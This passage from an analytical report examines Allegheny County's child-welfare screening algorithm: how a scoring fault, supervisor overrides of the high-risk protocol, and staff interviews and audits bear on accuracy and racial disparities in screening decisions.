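Staff could reach a sensible decision without a correct score because they had the caller's account and the family's true history in the Data Warehouse, and many had screened referrals for years before the tool existed. The researchers wonder whether people hired later, who have never worked without a score, would do as well. This is a bigger concern ten years after the launch than it was in 2020. Later versions of the tool also hide the number on referrals under the protocol, so screeners have less chance of noticing an odd score.

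The Allegheny County Department of Human Services takes the study as evidence that staff treat the score as useful information without relying on it too much. The study supports that reading fairly well, but it is weaker evidence that staff recognized and corrected wrong scores, because a screener who never looked at the score could have produced the same pattern. That screener would read the family's real history in the Data Warehouse and investigate families with long histories, and those decisions would agree with a corrected score calculated from the same history. Even before the tool was introduced, staff were more likely to investigate families that the model would have scored highly. Staff also don't seem to have noticed the fault itself, since the researchers write that they might have detected it if the tool had displayed its inputs.

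The errors also followed a pattern. A lookup that wrongly returns zero changes nothing for a family with no records, so the largest underestimates were probably for families with long histories, whom staff had other reasons to investigate. The researchers checked this by predicting the size of the error from other data about each referral, and their predictions were much more accurate than guessing.

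The corrected scores may also be flawed, because the researchers calculated them from later records, in which the adults' roles had sometimes changed. For example, staff might have since identified a different person as the perpetrator. If an investigation found an adult with a worse record, the corrected score would rise, and staff would appear to have caught an underestimate when the investigation itself had raised the score. The researchers think these changes had little effect on scores.

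### When the fault moved a referral across the cutoff

In the 2020 study, staff investigated 66 percent of the referrals that displayed the alert, but only 57 percent of those that displayed it by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues took this as a sign that staff were more willing to override an alert when it was wrong. But the reanalysis counted only 41 referrals with mistaken alerts, so the underlying rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 72 percent, and the difference may be due to chance.

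If anything, the reanalysis suggests that staff give in to wrong alerts. After adjusting for the corrected score, the allegation, the screener and the month, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high when a wrong alert appeared. These investigations were also less likely to lead to services or a reopened case. The first result missed the strict significance threshold the researchers had set (*p* = 0.02 against 0.01), so they call this only a hint that the alert drew staff into unneeded investigations. The evidence that staff resist wrong alerts and the evidence that they give in to them both come from a few dozen families, so neither conclusion is safe.

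There is far more data on missing alerts. Staff investigated about 77 percent of the referrals that should have been mandatory, whether or not the alert appeared. The 2020 study found that this held even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. This is reassuring for child safety, because a missing alert did not make staff much more likely to screen out a high-risk family.

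The regression in the reanalysis allows a rough estimate of the alert's effect, which appears small. Among families whose displayed scores were too low, also losing the alert reduced the odds of an investigation by about 20 percent. That would lower a 77 percent chance of an investigation to about 73 percent.

The four-point effect is small next to the 21-point rise among families under the high-risk protocol in 2019–20. The estimate is probably too low, since the families that lost the alert tended to have histories that would have worried staff anyway. The later protocol may also have been stronger, since it showed a notice instead of the number and no known fault suppressed that notice. But most of the referrals behind the first version's increase in high-risk investigations never displayed the alert, so the sign-off cannot explain most of that increase. The researchers suggest that staff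 responded to displayed scores that were still fairly high, and that the tool may have led them to pay more attention to family history in general.

Judges seem to make the opposite kind of error from hotline staff. The researchers cite a study of miscalculated sentencing recommendations in Maryland, where judges tended to accept recommendations that were too lenient for violent offenses and to discount those that were too harsh. Hotline staff resisted scores that were too low and may have accepted alerts they should have ignored. Decision-makers may accept errors more readily when the errors favor the option they already consider safer.

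### Decisions by the score alone

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened between August 2016 and May 2018 if the county had investigated every discretionary referral scoring 15 or above and screened out the rest. They chose 15 because the software labeled scores from 15 to 20 "high risk" and because this cutoff would have led to roughly as many investigations as staff opened. They used corrected scores.

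In this simulation, the county would have investigated 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff's actual decisions narrowed the gap to 9 points but were less accurate, at 46.5 percent compared with 51.0 percent for the score alone. The researchers counted an investigation as accurate if a court removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a screen-out as accurate if neither happened.

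The finding of lower accuracy did not hold when the data changed. In April 2022, county staff told the researchers that they had used the wrong files to define the sample and exclude active families. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the analysis with the files the county recommended and published the results as *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

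| Measure | Score alone, first data | Staff, first data | Score alone, new data | Staff, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black children screened in | 71.0% | 61.8% | 67.9% | 50.2% |
| White children screened in | 51.0% | 52.8% | 50.0% | 43.1% |
| Racial gap in points | 20 | 9 | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| Accurate decisions | 51.0% | 46.5% | 48.4% | 50.4% |

On the new data, the racial result held up, but staff were slightly more accurate than the score, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any clear conclusion about which was better. The reversal may be partly because staff investigated fewer children, about 47 percent of Black and white children compared with about 59 percent under the simulated policy. By this definition, most high-scoring children did not need an investigation, so investigating fewer of them tends to make decisions look more accurate.

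The racial gap is also in doubt because the share of families investigated differed between staff decisions and the simulated policy. De-Arteaga and colleagues ran another simulation that kept the number of investigations the same. If the county had investigated the referrals with the highest displayed scores, it would have screened in 66 percent of those with a Black child and 51 percent of the others. Staff screened in 62 and 53 percent. The difference was larger for poverty, where the score alone would have produced an 11-point gap between poorer neighborhoods and the rest, compared with about one point in staff decisions.

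Staff narrowed the racial gap both by closing high-scoring referrals about Black children and by opening low-scoring referrals about white children. In the first dataset, they closed referrals that the score would have opened for 22.3 percent of Black children and 17.6 percent of white children. They opened referrals that the score would have closed for about 13 percent of Black children and 19 percent of white children. (The last two figures are calculated from the paper's totals, because its text gives different figures that don't add up.) Much of the correction therefore came from investigating white families with low scores, which doesn't count as an override under the high-risk rule.

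### How staff explained their decisions

Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors at the hotline in July 2021. In one referral, a judge had asked the county to look into a family after a child's juvenile probation hearing. The family had a long record of behavioral health services, so the screener guessed that the score would be high before running the tool, and it was 20. The screener still wanted to close the referral, because the child was already locked up and an investigation of the home would have done little good.

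Another screener recommended investigating a family that scored 11. A friend had reported a single mother of four for drug use and neglect. The combination of drugs, young children, dental problems and a truancy report from the month before worried the screener. The screener would have closed the referral if only one or two of these had been present.

These are plausible examples of people using facts that a model trained on administrative records would miss or weigh badly. Several workers also said they discounted scores that seemed to reflect heavy use of public services, and five said they considered racial bias in who gets reported. Others said they ignored race, and one supervisor called the narrower gap "not the intention, just the outcome."

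The interviews are weaker as an explanation of the 2016–18 figures. At least three years after the decisions, the researchers showed workers the racial gaps and asked how they interpreted them. By then, workers were using a newer version of the tool. One complained that the score didn't account for the allegation, although the version introduced in late 2018 includes the type of allegation.

### Whether the score alone is a fair comparison

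The county could object that it never meant the tool to run alone, as it does in the simulation. In its April 2024 review, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services writes that the AFST should "complement, not replace" human decisions. Cheng and colleagues accept this, but they ran the simulation because some critics feared that the county might one day automate screening to save money.

The reply is a good objection to the headline figure. The reduction from 20 points to 9 comes from comparing staff decisions with a policy that nobody used. A more natural comparison is with the decisions staff made before they had the tool. In the new data, the gap barely changed, from 7.8 points before the tool was introduced to 7.1 points afterwards, though Rittenhouse and colleagues, with more years of data, found a clearer narrowing. Staff seem to have kept the score from widening the gap, which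 is useful but less impressive than cutting it in half.

Still, the county can't dismiss the simulation entirely, because the high-risk rule automates part of the decision. If supervisors never overrode the rule, the score would determine the outcome for about a quarter of children. A more relevant comparison may be one in which the county enforces the rule without exceptions and leaves all other decisions to staff.

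Overrides of the mandatory rule probably did reduce the racial gap, but by far less than the 11 points in the headline comparison. On the new data, 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children had scores in the mandatory range, a difference of 11.7 points. If staff closed between a fifth and a third of these referrals, at the same rate for both races, investigating all of them would have widened the overall gap by roughly 2 to 4 points. Equal rates are a reasonable assumption, since De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant racial difference in how staff responded to high-risk referrals.

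A supervisor could also narrow the gap without reducing mistakes, by closing referrals that should have been investigated. If children in one group face more danger on average, a fair system will investigate more of them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate warranted from unwarranted differences.

### Why outcomes mislead

The most direct way to judge overrides is to see what happened to the children. Cheng and colleagues used their first data to do this for the 15,182 children's records with scores in the mandatory range. If the county had investigated all of them, 32.1 percent of the decisions would have been accurate by the definition above. Staff screened out 21 percent, and 37.5 percent of their decisions were accurate. The researchers conclude that discretion improved decisions about these children.

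But almost any overrides would have raised that figure, because most of the children were neither removed nor reported again. Suppose supervisors had picked the same 21 percent by drawing lots. Their expected accuracy would have been

0.79 × 32.1% + 0.21 × 67.9% ≈ 39.6%

which is slightly better than they really did. The same figures imply that about 37 percent of the screened-out children were later removed or reported again, compared with about 31 percent of those whom staff investigated. On this measure, staff were closing somewhat riskier referrals than the ones they kept. And closing every mandatory referral would have been 67.9 percent accurate, a good reason to distrust the measure.

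This does not show that supervisors chose badly. A teacher who reports a hungry child and sees nothing happen may well call again within two months, so closing a referral can cause the second report that makes the closure look like a mistake. The fault also kept the alert from appearing on many of these referrals, so closing them was not an override.

Counting only removals would bias the result the other way, in favor of overrides, because children are seldom removed without an investigation. One screener said of the agency, "we're the only ones that can remove the children." How sound overrides appear could therefore depend on whether a study counts new reports or removals.

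Counting removals also misses children whom the county protects without separating the family. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, found that screeners treated some groups of referrals as high-risk even though a model that predicts removals did not. If screeners always close a certain kind of call, there are no investigation results for those calls, and no statistical adjustment can supply them.

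### What a fair test would need

A fair test would use an outcome that the agency doesn't produce, such as hospital treatment for serious injuries. It would also have to establish what an investigation would have done for the families that supervisors exempted through overrides. The cleanest way to do that is for the county to investigate a randomly chosen half of those families anyway. If supervisors choose well, investigation should prevent fewer injuries in these families than in families investigated by default.

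The county would find it hard to defend such a trial to a family that was investigated after a professional had decided it didn't need to be, though it could answer that investigation is already the default for these referrals. The trial would also have to run for years. Staff screened out 928 children under the protocol in 2019–20, so a lottery would have put 464 in each group. If 5 percent of these children would be injured without an investigation, a single year of data could show a benefit only if investigations cut injuries by more than half.

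A trial like the one Grimon and Mills ran in Colorado would be easier to accept because it forces no decision on anyone. But it would test the score rather than the overrides.

Comparing strict supervisors with lenient ones would be cheaper. Researchers would have to compare supervisors who work the same shifts, since the calls that come in on nights and weekends may differ from those at other times. They would also need the score that staff saw at the time, because a later rerun can produce a different one, as the fault showed.

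Another way to assess overrides is to check whether supervisors agree on them. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a model to predict screeners' decisions, then measured whether each prediction depended on the past choices of many workers or only a few. The same method could separate the kinds of high-scoring referral that nearly every supervisor would close from those that only one or two would, where the decision depends on who is on duty. Agreement wouldn't prove that an override was correct, because supervisors can share a prejudice.

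All the direct evidence on override quality comes from the first version of the tool, and nobody appears to have published a similar study of later versions. The results from 2016 to 2018 may not apply to them. The model now accounts for the type of allegation, so a useful override has to rest on more specific information, such as the fact that the child is already in custody.

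## What screeners and supervisors say about disagreeing with a high score

Studies of override quality mostly treat hotline staff as a single decision-maker. In practice, a screener takes the call but only a supervisor can override the high-risk protocol, so the rule might move discretion from the screener to the supervisor. Investigation is the default, and closing a high-scoring referral requires reasons that only a supervisor can enter. A screener who knows this might stop arguing for closing borderline referrals. The supervisor might also take the blame if a child is later hurt.

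Researchers interviewed hotline staff around the launch and again five years later. Allegheny County hired the consulting firm Hornby Zeller Associates to study how it introduced the tool, and its Department of Human Services published the firm's report, *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018). In July 2016, just before the launch, the firm interviewed 12 screeners, 8 supervisors and 3 administrators. It surveyed screeners that September, when 16 of 21 replied, and again in early 2017, when 18 replied. It did not survey supervisors, the only people who can override the rule.

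Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues conducted the later interviews for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), spending about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. Cheng and colleagues used the same July 2021 visits for their study of racial disparities, so agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation. Only four of the nine screeners were sure they had ever done the job without the tool, so the interviews are better evidence of how the rule works than of what it changed.

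### Who decided before the tool

Screeners told Hornby Zeller that supervisors already made the screening decision before August 2016. Screeners said they collected information, discussed the report with their supervisor and often gave their view. One screener whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed remembered being surprised by supervisors' decisions in those years and thought decisions had since become a little more consistent.

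When the county launched the AFST, it began requiring screeners to rate each referral for risk and safety, run the tool and recommend a decision, which the supervisor would approve or change. Administrators said one goal of the project was to have more people making screening decisions. For most referrals, then, the county was trying to shift some discretion to screeners while introducing the high-risk rule.

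Rittenhouse and colleagues say screeners already made recommendations before the tool was introduced. Hornby Zeller's account is probably more reliable on the formal arrangement, because the firm interviewed 20 screening staff while the old system was still running. The two accounts may differ little, since a screener who "often gave input" was effectively making a recommendation.

Screeners never had the final decision, so the rule could not take it from them. The rest of the argument has to depend on the added difficulty of closing a referral.

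An agency without a cutoff can also have someone other than the call-taker make the screening decision. In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, a hotline worker records the allegation and a team later decides whether to investigate.

### Writing reasons against a score

Staff confirm that closing a high-risk referral takes extra work, because the supervisor has to type an explanation into an open text field. The tool's designers meant this step to make people slow down and reflect. Kawakami and colleagues report that workers found it tedious and of little value, and that they may sometimes accept a score they disagree with in order to avoid it.

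The researchers don't say how long an explanation takes to write or how many people had given in for this reason. Having to write one does not stop overrides, since supervisors kept making them in every period for which researchers have counted them.

The on-screen notice shows that the referral is high-risk and includes a child under 16, but it doesn't list the records that produced the score. A supervisor who has to explain why the family is an exception may therefore find it harder to know what to argue against.

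Several staff wanted help with this. In *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) showed 12 of the same 13 workers possible changes to the software. Six of the eight who considered a display of the factors behind a score found it helpful. One supervisor said the display would provide better evidence for an override if the main factors turned out to be irrelevant to the family. A screener wanted more detail than a list of factors, because a mother's fourth referral might be the fourth call about the same incident, from neighbors who were "sick of her."

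The county told staff little about how the model worked because it worried that they would enter information selectively to get the score they wanted. By 2021 most of the staff knew very little about which data the tool used, and one screener asked an interviewer to explain it. Yet in Hornby Zeller's second survey, 17 of 18 screeners had said they understood what the score predicted. Both findings can be true, because a screener may know that a 19 means a high risk of removal within two years without knowing why a particular family scored 19. The survey also relied on screeners' own accounts of what they understood, while the later researchers watched them work.

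The text field was also supposed to let staff report scores that looked wrong. Some said they rarely heard back, and others received replies they found dismissive or even hostile. One worker complained that "we are told why we're wrong." Some had stopped giving feedback. They also believed that they now disagreed with the tool less often and talked less with colleagues about its mistakes.

The county's records fit that impression, since the measured override rate was lower in 2019–20 than in most earlier counts. But rule changes could explain much of the difference, and 13 people's recollections aren't enough to distinguish the effect of those changes from the effect of discouragement.

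### Who watches the overrides

The county's published rules provide for a review of each override but don't specify who does it. Staff partly answered this when they told Kawakami and colleagues that they had attended, or heard about, monthly meetings where an internal analytics team discussed how often staff overrode mandatory screen-ins. Nobody knew whether the team had an acceptable rate in mind, but workers felt that they had exceeded an unspoken limit in some months. One supervisor said that "someone's watching" to make sure that staff assign most high-risk referrals for investigation.

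Some screeners and supervisors said that because of this, they sometimes went along with the tool against their own judgment. One worker, apparently a supervisor, described a typical case in which the allegation is minor and nobody has an immediate safety concern, but the family's history has triggered the protocol. The screener asks, "do I have to assign this?" The supervisor talks it through, aware that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool."

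This is the best evidence that paperwork is not the only way the rule affects decisions. But it shows only what staff believed and doesn't establish what the analytics team would have done. The team may have wanted to learn why staff disagreed with the tool, and staff may have taken this as a warning. In its April 2024 review, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledges that some screeners felt pressured, and treats the problem mainly as one of understanding and trust.

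If supervisors believe that the unit can override only so often, they might save overrides for the clearest exceptions, which could improve the average quality of the ones they make. But whether the county investigates a borderline family would then depend partly on how many other referrals supervisors had closed that month. Reviewing the written reasons for each override separately would avoid this problem.

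One supervisor told the researchers that caseworkers had complained about having to investigate referrals the supervisor had screened in only because of the protocol. The supervisor could not easily explain these decisions because caseworkers never see the score. While the researchers watched, the same supervisor closed a referral that scored 13, partly to avoid burdening caseworkers.

A screener estimated that the county would need at least 50 percent more caseworkers if staff always followed the tool. That is probably too high. In simulations by Cheng and colleagues, and later by Stapleton and colleagues, using data from 2016 to 2018, following the score alone would have produced about 7 to 25 percent more investigations, depending on the version of the data. Still, the estimate suggests why supervisors might resist a default that sends more work to their colleagues, especially when caseloads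 are already heavy.

### Do screeners stop arguing?

Kawakami and colleagues saw one screener, who had planned to recommend closing a referral, recommend an investigation instead after seeing a high score. The screener explained, "I have to recommend it," but the score was below the cutoff, so no default applied. The same screener had told the researchers that the tool had never changed a recommendation.

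The researchers saw screeners use the tool to make only seven recommendations, so a single reversal is striking but is little evidence of how often this happens. If screeners regularly treated any high score as an order to investigate, investigations of families just below the cutoff should have risen after screeners began using the tool, but Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found hardly any change. Either reversals like this one are uncommon, or supervisors and other screeners offset them.

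Other screeners said they ignored the score. "I decide whatever I think," one said, and another thought the tool should have no role at all. These statements deserve some caution, because a colleague who said much the same thing then did the opposite. But staff did sometimes act on such views. The screener who wanted to close the referral about a child already in custody apparently thought it was still worth saying so despite the score of 20.

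The early surveys suggest that screeners were willing to raise objections. In early 2017, 15 of the 18 screeners who replied to Hornby Zeller said they had at least occasionally seen scores that seemed inaccurate. Nine said they notified a supervisor when this happened, although telling a supervisor that a score looks wrong is a smaller step than recommending an override.

Screeners' use of the score varied widely:

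| How often the score informed the recommendation, early 2017 | Screeners |
|---|---|
| Always | 2 |
| Mostly | 5 |
| Sometimes | 6 |
| Rarely | 4 |
| Never | 1 |

Three of the screeners who did not use the score said they had decided before running the tool. The question excluded mandatory referrals, so the answers don't cover cases in which the mandatory screen-in rule might have kept screeners from voicing disagreement. In the open comments, some screeners expected mandatory screen-ins to change their practice, while others objected to applying the rule to families who already had an open case. Before the launch, one administrator worried that the rule would send investigators to families even when nothing the caller said seemed to warrant it.

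Screeners also seem to treat the low-risk default differently. Cheng and colleagues watched one handle a report that a mother was withholding her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine. The low-risk notice appeared, but the screener considered the allegation serious and planned to override it and recommend an investigation. The screener spoke of overriding a default as an ordinary part of the job, whereas the question about the high-risk notice was whether staff had to obey it. These are only two cases, but they fit the rules, which require more for a screen-out than for an investigation.

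The county could test this part of the argument with records it probably already has. Screeners rate risk and safety before they see the score, and in 2017 the software locked those ratings once the score appeared. (One screener asked the county to unlock them so that staff could adjust a recommendation later.) If a screener gave a family the lowest ratings but recommended an investigation after seeing the high-risk notice, the file would contain both the screener's first opinion and the later recommendation.

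A screener who makes a change of that kind may have learned from the score, as the county wants, rather than given in to it. An old record that screeners missed may be a good reason to change their minds. But a family that barely reaches 18 is hardly riskier than one that barely misses it. If screeners gave both families the same low ratings but recommended investigating the first much more often, the default or the notice would be the more likely cause. Analysts could use this comparison to see whether screeners were holding back recommendations they would have made about an almost identical family.

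### Deciding together

Hotline staff discuss referrals informally, whereas the argument also assumes that the screener makes a recommendation and the supervisor then rules on it. Staff work close together in one room, overhear one another's calls and ask for opinions across the cubicles. Cheng and colleagues saw a screener go to a supervisor's desk to discuss a referral that was awaiting a final decision. Supervisors also consult one another, and one told Kawakami and colleagues that they might puzzle together over a score of 19 when nothing in the allegation seemed to justify it.

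*Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Workload*, which analyzed the agency's data from 2017 to 2022, likewise reports that screeners and supervisors often discuss the evidence and decide jointly. This makes it hard to say that discretion has moved from one to the other. It also complicates any study of written recommendations, because if the two settle a referral in conversation before the screener enters a recommendation, the records will show agreement even if the screener initially disagreed.

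Supervisors depend heavily on what the screener has found. Kawakami and colleagues observed two supervisors make 14 decisions with the tool in a total of 90 minutes, or about one every six and a half minutes. Screeners told Hornby Zeller in 2016 that they took 25 to 35 minutes on average to gather the information and write the report. A supervisor can send a report back for more detail or order a field screen, but usually has little time to gather the information again.

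One screener described a referral whose score seemed high mainly because of the father's record. The screener knew that the father was in jail and had no contact with the child. Nobody had an immediate safety concern, and staff overrode the tool. The supervisor had the authority to do this, but the reason came from the screener. An override is much easier to justify when the screener writes such details into the report, and may be impossible without them.

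So screeners can still influence high-scoring referrals without the power to override. Cheng and Chouldechova found that senior screeners had higher screen-in rates, which also suggests that it still matters who takes the call. But that finding covers referrals in general, and a screener's influence could be weaker under the protocol.

Screeners and supervisors are not equals even when they talk things over, because supervisors still make the final decisions and answer for the override rate. When asked why a supervisor might side with the tool over a screener's recommendation, one screener guessed that the supervisor would be following directives from the administration. A screener who believes this may raise a concern in conversation but give it up sooner than before. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how often that happens.

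### Running the tool again

Staff could also respond to a score they didn't understand by changing the referral slightly and running the tool again. Screeners and supervisors told Kawakami and colleagues that they might leave out a relative, note the score, then put the relative back and compare the two results. One screener recalled a mother with no child welfare history whose referral became an automatic screen-in when staff added the father. The screener said this was because the father had children with other people who had a long history with the agency.

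The researchers describe these reruns as attempts to learn how the tool works and do not report anyone using one to avoid the protocol. Staff have limited ability to do so, because the tool uses the saved referral and they must document the family accurately. But screeners decide how to categorize an allegation and sometimes whether to include a distant relative on the referral. One worker who believed that the allegation type affected the score tried not to "go super crazy on allegations," to avoid raising it unfairly.

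That choice gives the screener a little influence over whether the default applies. It creates no override for the analytics team to count and no written reason for anyone to review. If the county makes open disagreement unpleasant enough, some screeners may act on their disagreement through data entry instead.

Reruns also matter for the comparison of families just above and just below the cutoff, because that comparison depends on staff being unable to choose which side a family falls on. A screener who has run the referral with and without an uncle knows whether including him triggers the protocol.

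Even without reruns, staff became good at guessing scores. Screeners used to bet informally on what a family would get. According to Kawakami and colleagues, *Automating Inequality*, Virginia Eubanks's critical 2018 book covering the AFST's early period, also reported that workers could often predict the score. If a screener can tell from a family's file that the notice is coming, the rule may influence the write-up before anyone runs the tool.

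Many staff believed that every extra person on a referral raised the score, which was only partly right. In the model, extra parents and alleged perpetrators raise it, but extra children lower it slightly. Staff also knew of a protocol that automatically screened in high-risk referrals with children under three, although the published high-risk rule covers children under 16. They may have been thinking of the separate rule that requires a field screen for very young children.

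One supervisor reported that a score fell from 14 to 7 on a rerun although nobody had changed the referral. The researchers don't identify the cause. If a score changed that much near the cutoff, the county would investigate the family by default after one run and leave the decision to staff after another. Supervisors who have seen a score change like this have some reason to distrust a notice that doesn't show the score.

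### Older tools with the same sign-off

Agencies required a supervisor's approval to depart from a risk tool's result long before they had predictive models. The best-known of these older systems is Structured Decision Making (SDM), a family of standard forms that workers fill in to assess a case. About two thirds of states use a version of its risk tool, according to an April 2024 review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. In some versions, a worker who disagrees with the result for a reason the form doesn't cover can make a "discretionary override," but only with a supervisor's approval.

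If the approval requirement alone were enough to shift discretion from workers to supervisors, it should have done so in these agencies too. But workers using SDM answer the questions themselves, and some of the questions call for judgment. A worker who thinks a family needs no further attention may be able to reach that result by interpreting an ambiguous question in the family's favor, without asking for an override. Allegheny's screeners mostly don't have this option.

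Allegheny's tool takes most of its information directly from county databases, so a screener can't decide that a mother's three earlier referrals were too trivial to count. This removes one way for workers to distort the result. The county's review lists subjective questions and errors in filling out forms among the weaknesses of manual tools, and cites Emily Bosk's 2018 study of child welfare decisions, *What Counts?*, among the work documenting such problems. But because screeners can't adjust these inputs, more disagreements have to go through the supervisor. Automating the inputs may therefore make screeners as dependent on supervisors as the sign-off requirement does.

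Before August 2016, Allegheny used no formal assessment tool. Screeners searched records at their own discretion, and then they were given a score they could barely adjust, so some of their frustration may come from having any standard tool at all. Kawakami and colleagues cite research by Saxena and colleagues in agencies with simpler tools, where workers also felt that the tools' recommendations conflicted with how they had learned to do the job.

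In Allegheny, the conflict is partly about what a screening decision is for. Some staff thought they should ask whether a child is safe now, and did not accept a prediction about the next two years as a reason to investigate. One supervisor gave the example of a 15- or 16-year-old reported only for truancy, whose family's records produce a high score. Better training on the model would not settle this disagreement, because the supervisor may understand the prediction and still think it irrelevant to whether someone should visit the home this week.

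### Who takes the blame

The interviews offer the least support for the idea that supervisors go along with the default because they fear blame if a child is hurt. The staff whom Kawakami and colleagues quote had a more routine worry, that the administration would accuse them of not using the tool. Hornby Zeller did not ask about blame in its surveys. Fear of blame is still plausible, and Albright's research on bail judges suggests that a recommendation can change decisions by changing who looks responsible for a mistake.

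Supervisors made the decision before 2016 too, so they would also have been responsible for a disastrous screen-out then. The protocol adds a record of the warning and the override, and the written explanation could make that record better or worse for the supervisor. A careful note that the father was in jail and had no contact with the child is a better defense than an empty file.

Screeners may also have become easier to blame. Before the tool, they mainly passed on information and gave opinions in conversation, but now they enter ratings and a recommendation. If closing a referral turns out to be a mistake, the supervisor is on record as having closed it, and the screener is on record too if they recommended closing it. A cautious screener therefore has a reason to recommend investigating high-scoring families, apart from any deference to the supervisor or trust in the score.

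The county's reviews of child deaths and near-deaths might show whether these fears are realistic. If reviewers regularly ask who overrode the protocol but don't mention supervisors who closed similar referrals just below the cutoff, staff would be right to think that an override puts them at extra risk.

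## Outside audits and complaints about who lands above the cutoff

Hotline staff can dispute a high score, but the families on the referral can't. Lawyers, journalists and researchers outside the county have objected to this, and to how many Black families and parents with disabilities score above the cutoff, which they consider too high a number. The county usually answers that staff can always override the tool.

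### Which households the model selects

Researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organization, and the nonprofit Human Rights Data Analysis Group conducted the most detailed outside audit. In *The Devil is in the Details*, Samant, Shemtov and colleagues (2023) argue that technical choices, such as how to combine siblings' scores, amount to public policy even though nobody debates them as such.

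The county gave the researchers anonymized records of children on referrals from 2010 to 2014, with about 800 variables. These were nearly the same data that the developers used to build the second version of the AFST. The county also supplied the weights of several versions of the model and three months of live data from early 2021. Most of the audit concerns the model in use in July 2021, which the researchers call version 2.1. (In a chart in its April 2024 review, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services labels scores from July 2019 onward as third-version scores, so the numbering differs between sources.)

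The ACLU researchers applied this model and the current protocol to the old referrals. The high-risk protocol would have covered 33 percent of Black households and 20 percent of other households. Like the county, they counted a household as Black if the data listed anyone on the referral as Black. All these referrals predate the tool, so the percentages describe whom the model would have selected, not whom the county investigated.

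The 13-point gap between Black and other households is close to the 11.7-point gap that Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues found between Black and white children for scores in the first version's mandatory range. The match is partly luck, because the two analyses used different models and years, and one counted households and the other children. But together they suggest that rebuilding the model did not remove the gap.

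In its April 2024 review, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services writes that the tool is "reducing, not increasing, racial disparities." The review relies mainly on before-and-after studies, which found that staff came to treat Black and white families with similar scores more alike. That finding is compatible with the audit, because staff can treat all families that score 19 the same way even if far more of those families are Black.

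The ACLU researchers asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when they published.

### One high-scoring child is enough

The county bases the protocol on the highest score among the children on a referral. The ACLU researchers give the example of an invented family whose children are 5, 10 and 15 years old and score 5, 10 and 18. The caller is worried about the five-year-old, but the 15-year-old's score puts the family under the high-risk protocol. If the county used only the five-year-old's score, the screener would see a 5 and the software would set no default, because the low-risk protocol excludes families with a child under 7. The county could also show all three scores, so that the screener could see that the five-year-old has the lowest.

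Using the highest score among a family's children raises the share of families above the cutoff because each additional child is another chance to exceed it. About 15 percent of children score above the cutoff. If siblings' scores were independent, about 61 percent of three-child families would have no child above it (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85), and about 39 percent would have at least one.

Siblings' scores are not independent, because siblings usually share a home, a parent's jail record and earlier referrals. The real figure is therefore lower. A simple way to see the effect is to suppose that in half of families the siblings always fall on the same side of the cutoff, while in the other half their scores are independent:

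| Children on the referral | Scores independent | Siblings always alike in half of families | Siblings always alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 28% | 21% | 15% |
| 3 | 39% | 27% | 15% |
| 5 | 56% | 35% | 15% |

The table assumes that each child's chance of passing stays at 15 percent however many siblings there are. In the second version of the model, extra children slightly lower each child's score, which offsets some of the increase.

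There is a reasonable case for using the highest score. An investigator visits the whole household, and a court has more chances to remove at least one child from a larger family. County staff had to assess every child on a referral long before the AFST. In its documents, the county calls the choice of which child to list as the alleged victim "somewhat arbitrary," so scoring only that child could miss a sibling in more danger.

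But the highest of several predictions is the most likely to be too high. If the model overestimates one sibling's risk and underestimates another's, the screen reflects the overestimate. The county could limit how many families are affected by ranking households instead of children and applying the default only to the top 15 percent of households. Large families would still be overrepresented, though some of that would reflect a real difference in risk.

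Family size doesn't explain the racial gap, because Black households had higher scores, on average, than other households with the same number of children. When the ACLU researchers looked at children's individual scores, Black and non-Black children were about equally common at each score except 1 and 20. The gap at high scores was much larger when they used one score per household.

The choice between measuring by child and by household also affects how accurate the tool appears. The developers mostly checked whether each child's score predicted that child's removal. The ACLU researchers tried six combinations of scores and outcomes, including the alleged victim's score and the removal of any child in the household. The tool often looked best when they measured it as the developers had. When they measured it by household, which is closer to how staff use it, they sometimes found lower accuracy,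 more false alarms and larger racial differences.

### Records that count against a family for good

Some of the model's inputs record whether a person has ever been in a public system, however long ago. A parent who spent one night in the county jail at 19 still has that mark at 40, even if no conviction followed. The ACLU researchers found that such records were much more common in Black households:

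| At least one person on the referral has ever been in | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| Juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| Allegheny County Jail | 65% | 40% |
| Public benefits data | 97% | 80% |

The audited version used jail and juvenile probation records but left out some of the public benefits data included in the first version. Using the household's highest score adds to the effect, since every extra person on a referral may bring in an old record. Among referrals with five or more people, the protocol would have covered 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of other households.

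The researchers then rebuilt the model without some of these inputs. By the developers' measure of accuracy, the model with the original inputs was right 73.9 percent of the time. Leaving out either the juvenile probation records or all the "ever in" variables lowered that to 73.7 percent.

By accepting this tiny loss, the county could have put fewer families under the protocol because of old records. Without the probation data, the model labeled over 10 percent fewer families with a probation record as high-risk. The benefit to Black families as a group was smaller. In referrals with five or more people, dropping the "ever in" variables reduced the racial gap only from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points. Other inputs, such as earlier referrals, probably carry much of the same information.

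Some child welfare workers seem to share this objection to old records. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) examines transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. When their decisions differed from the score, the caseworkers said this was because the algorithm gave too much weight to history and lacked context. They did not oppose algorithms on principle.

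### Disability and behavioral health

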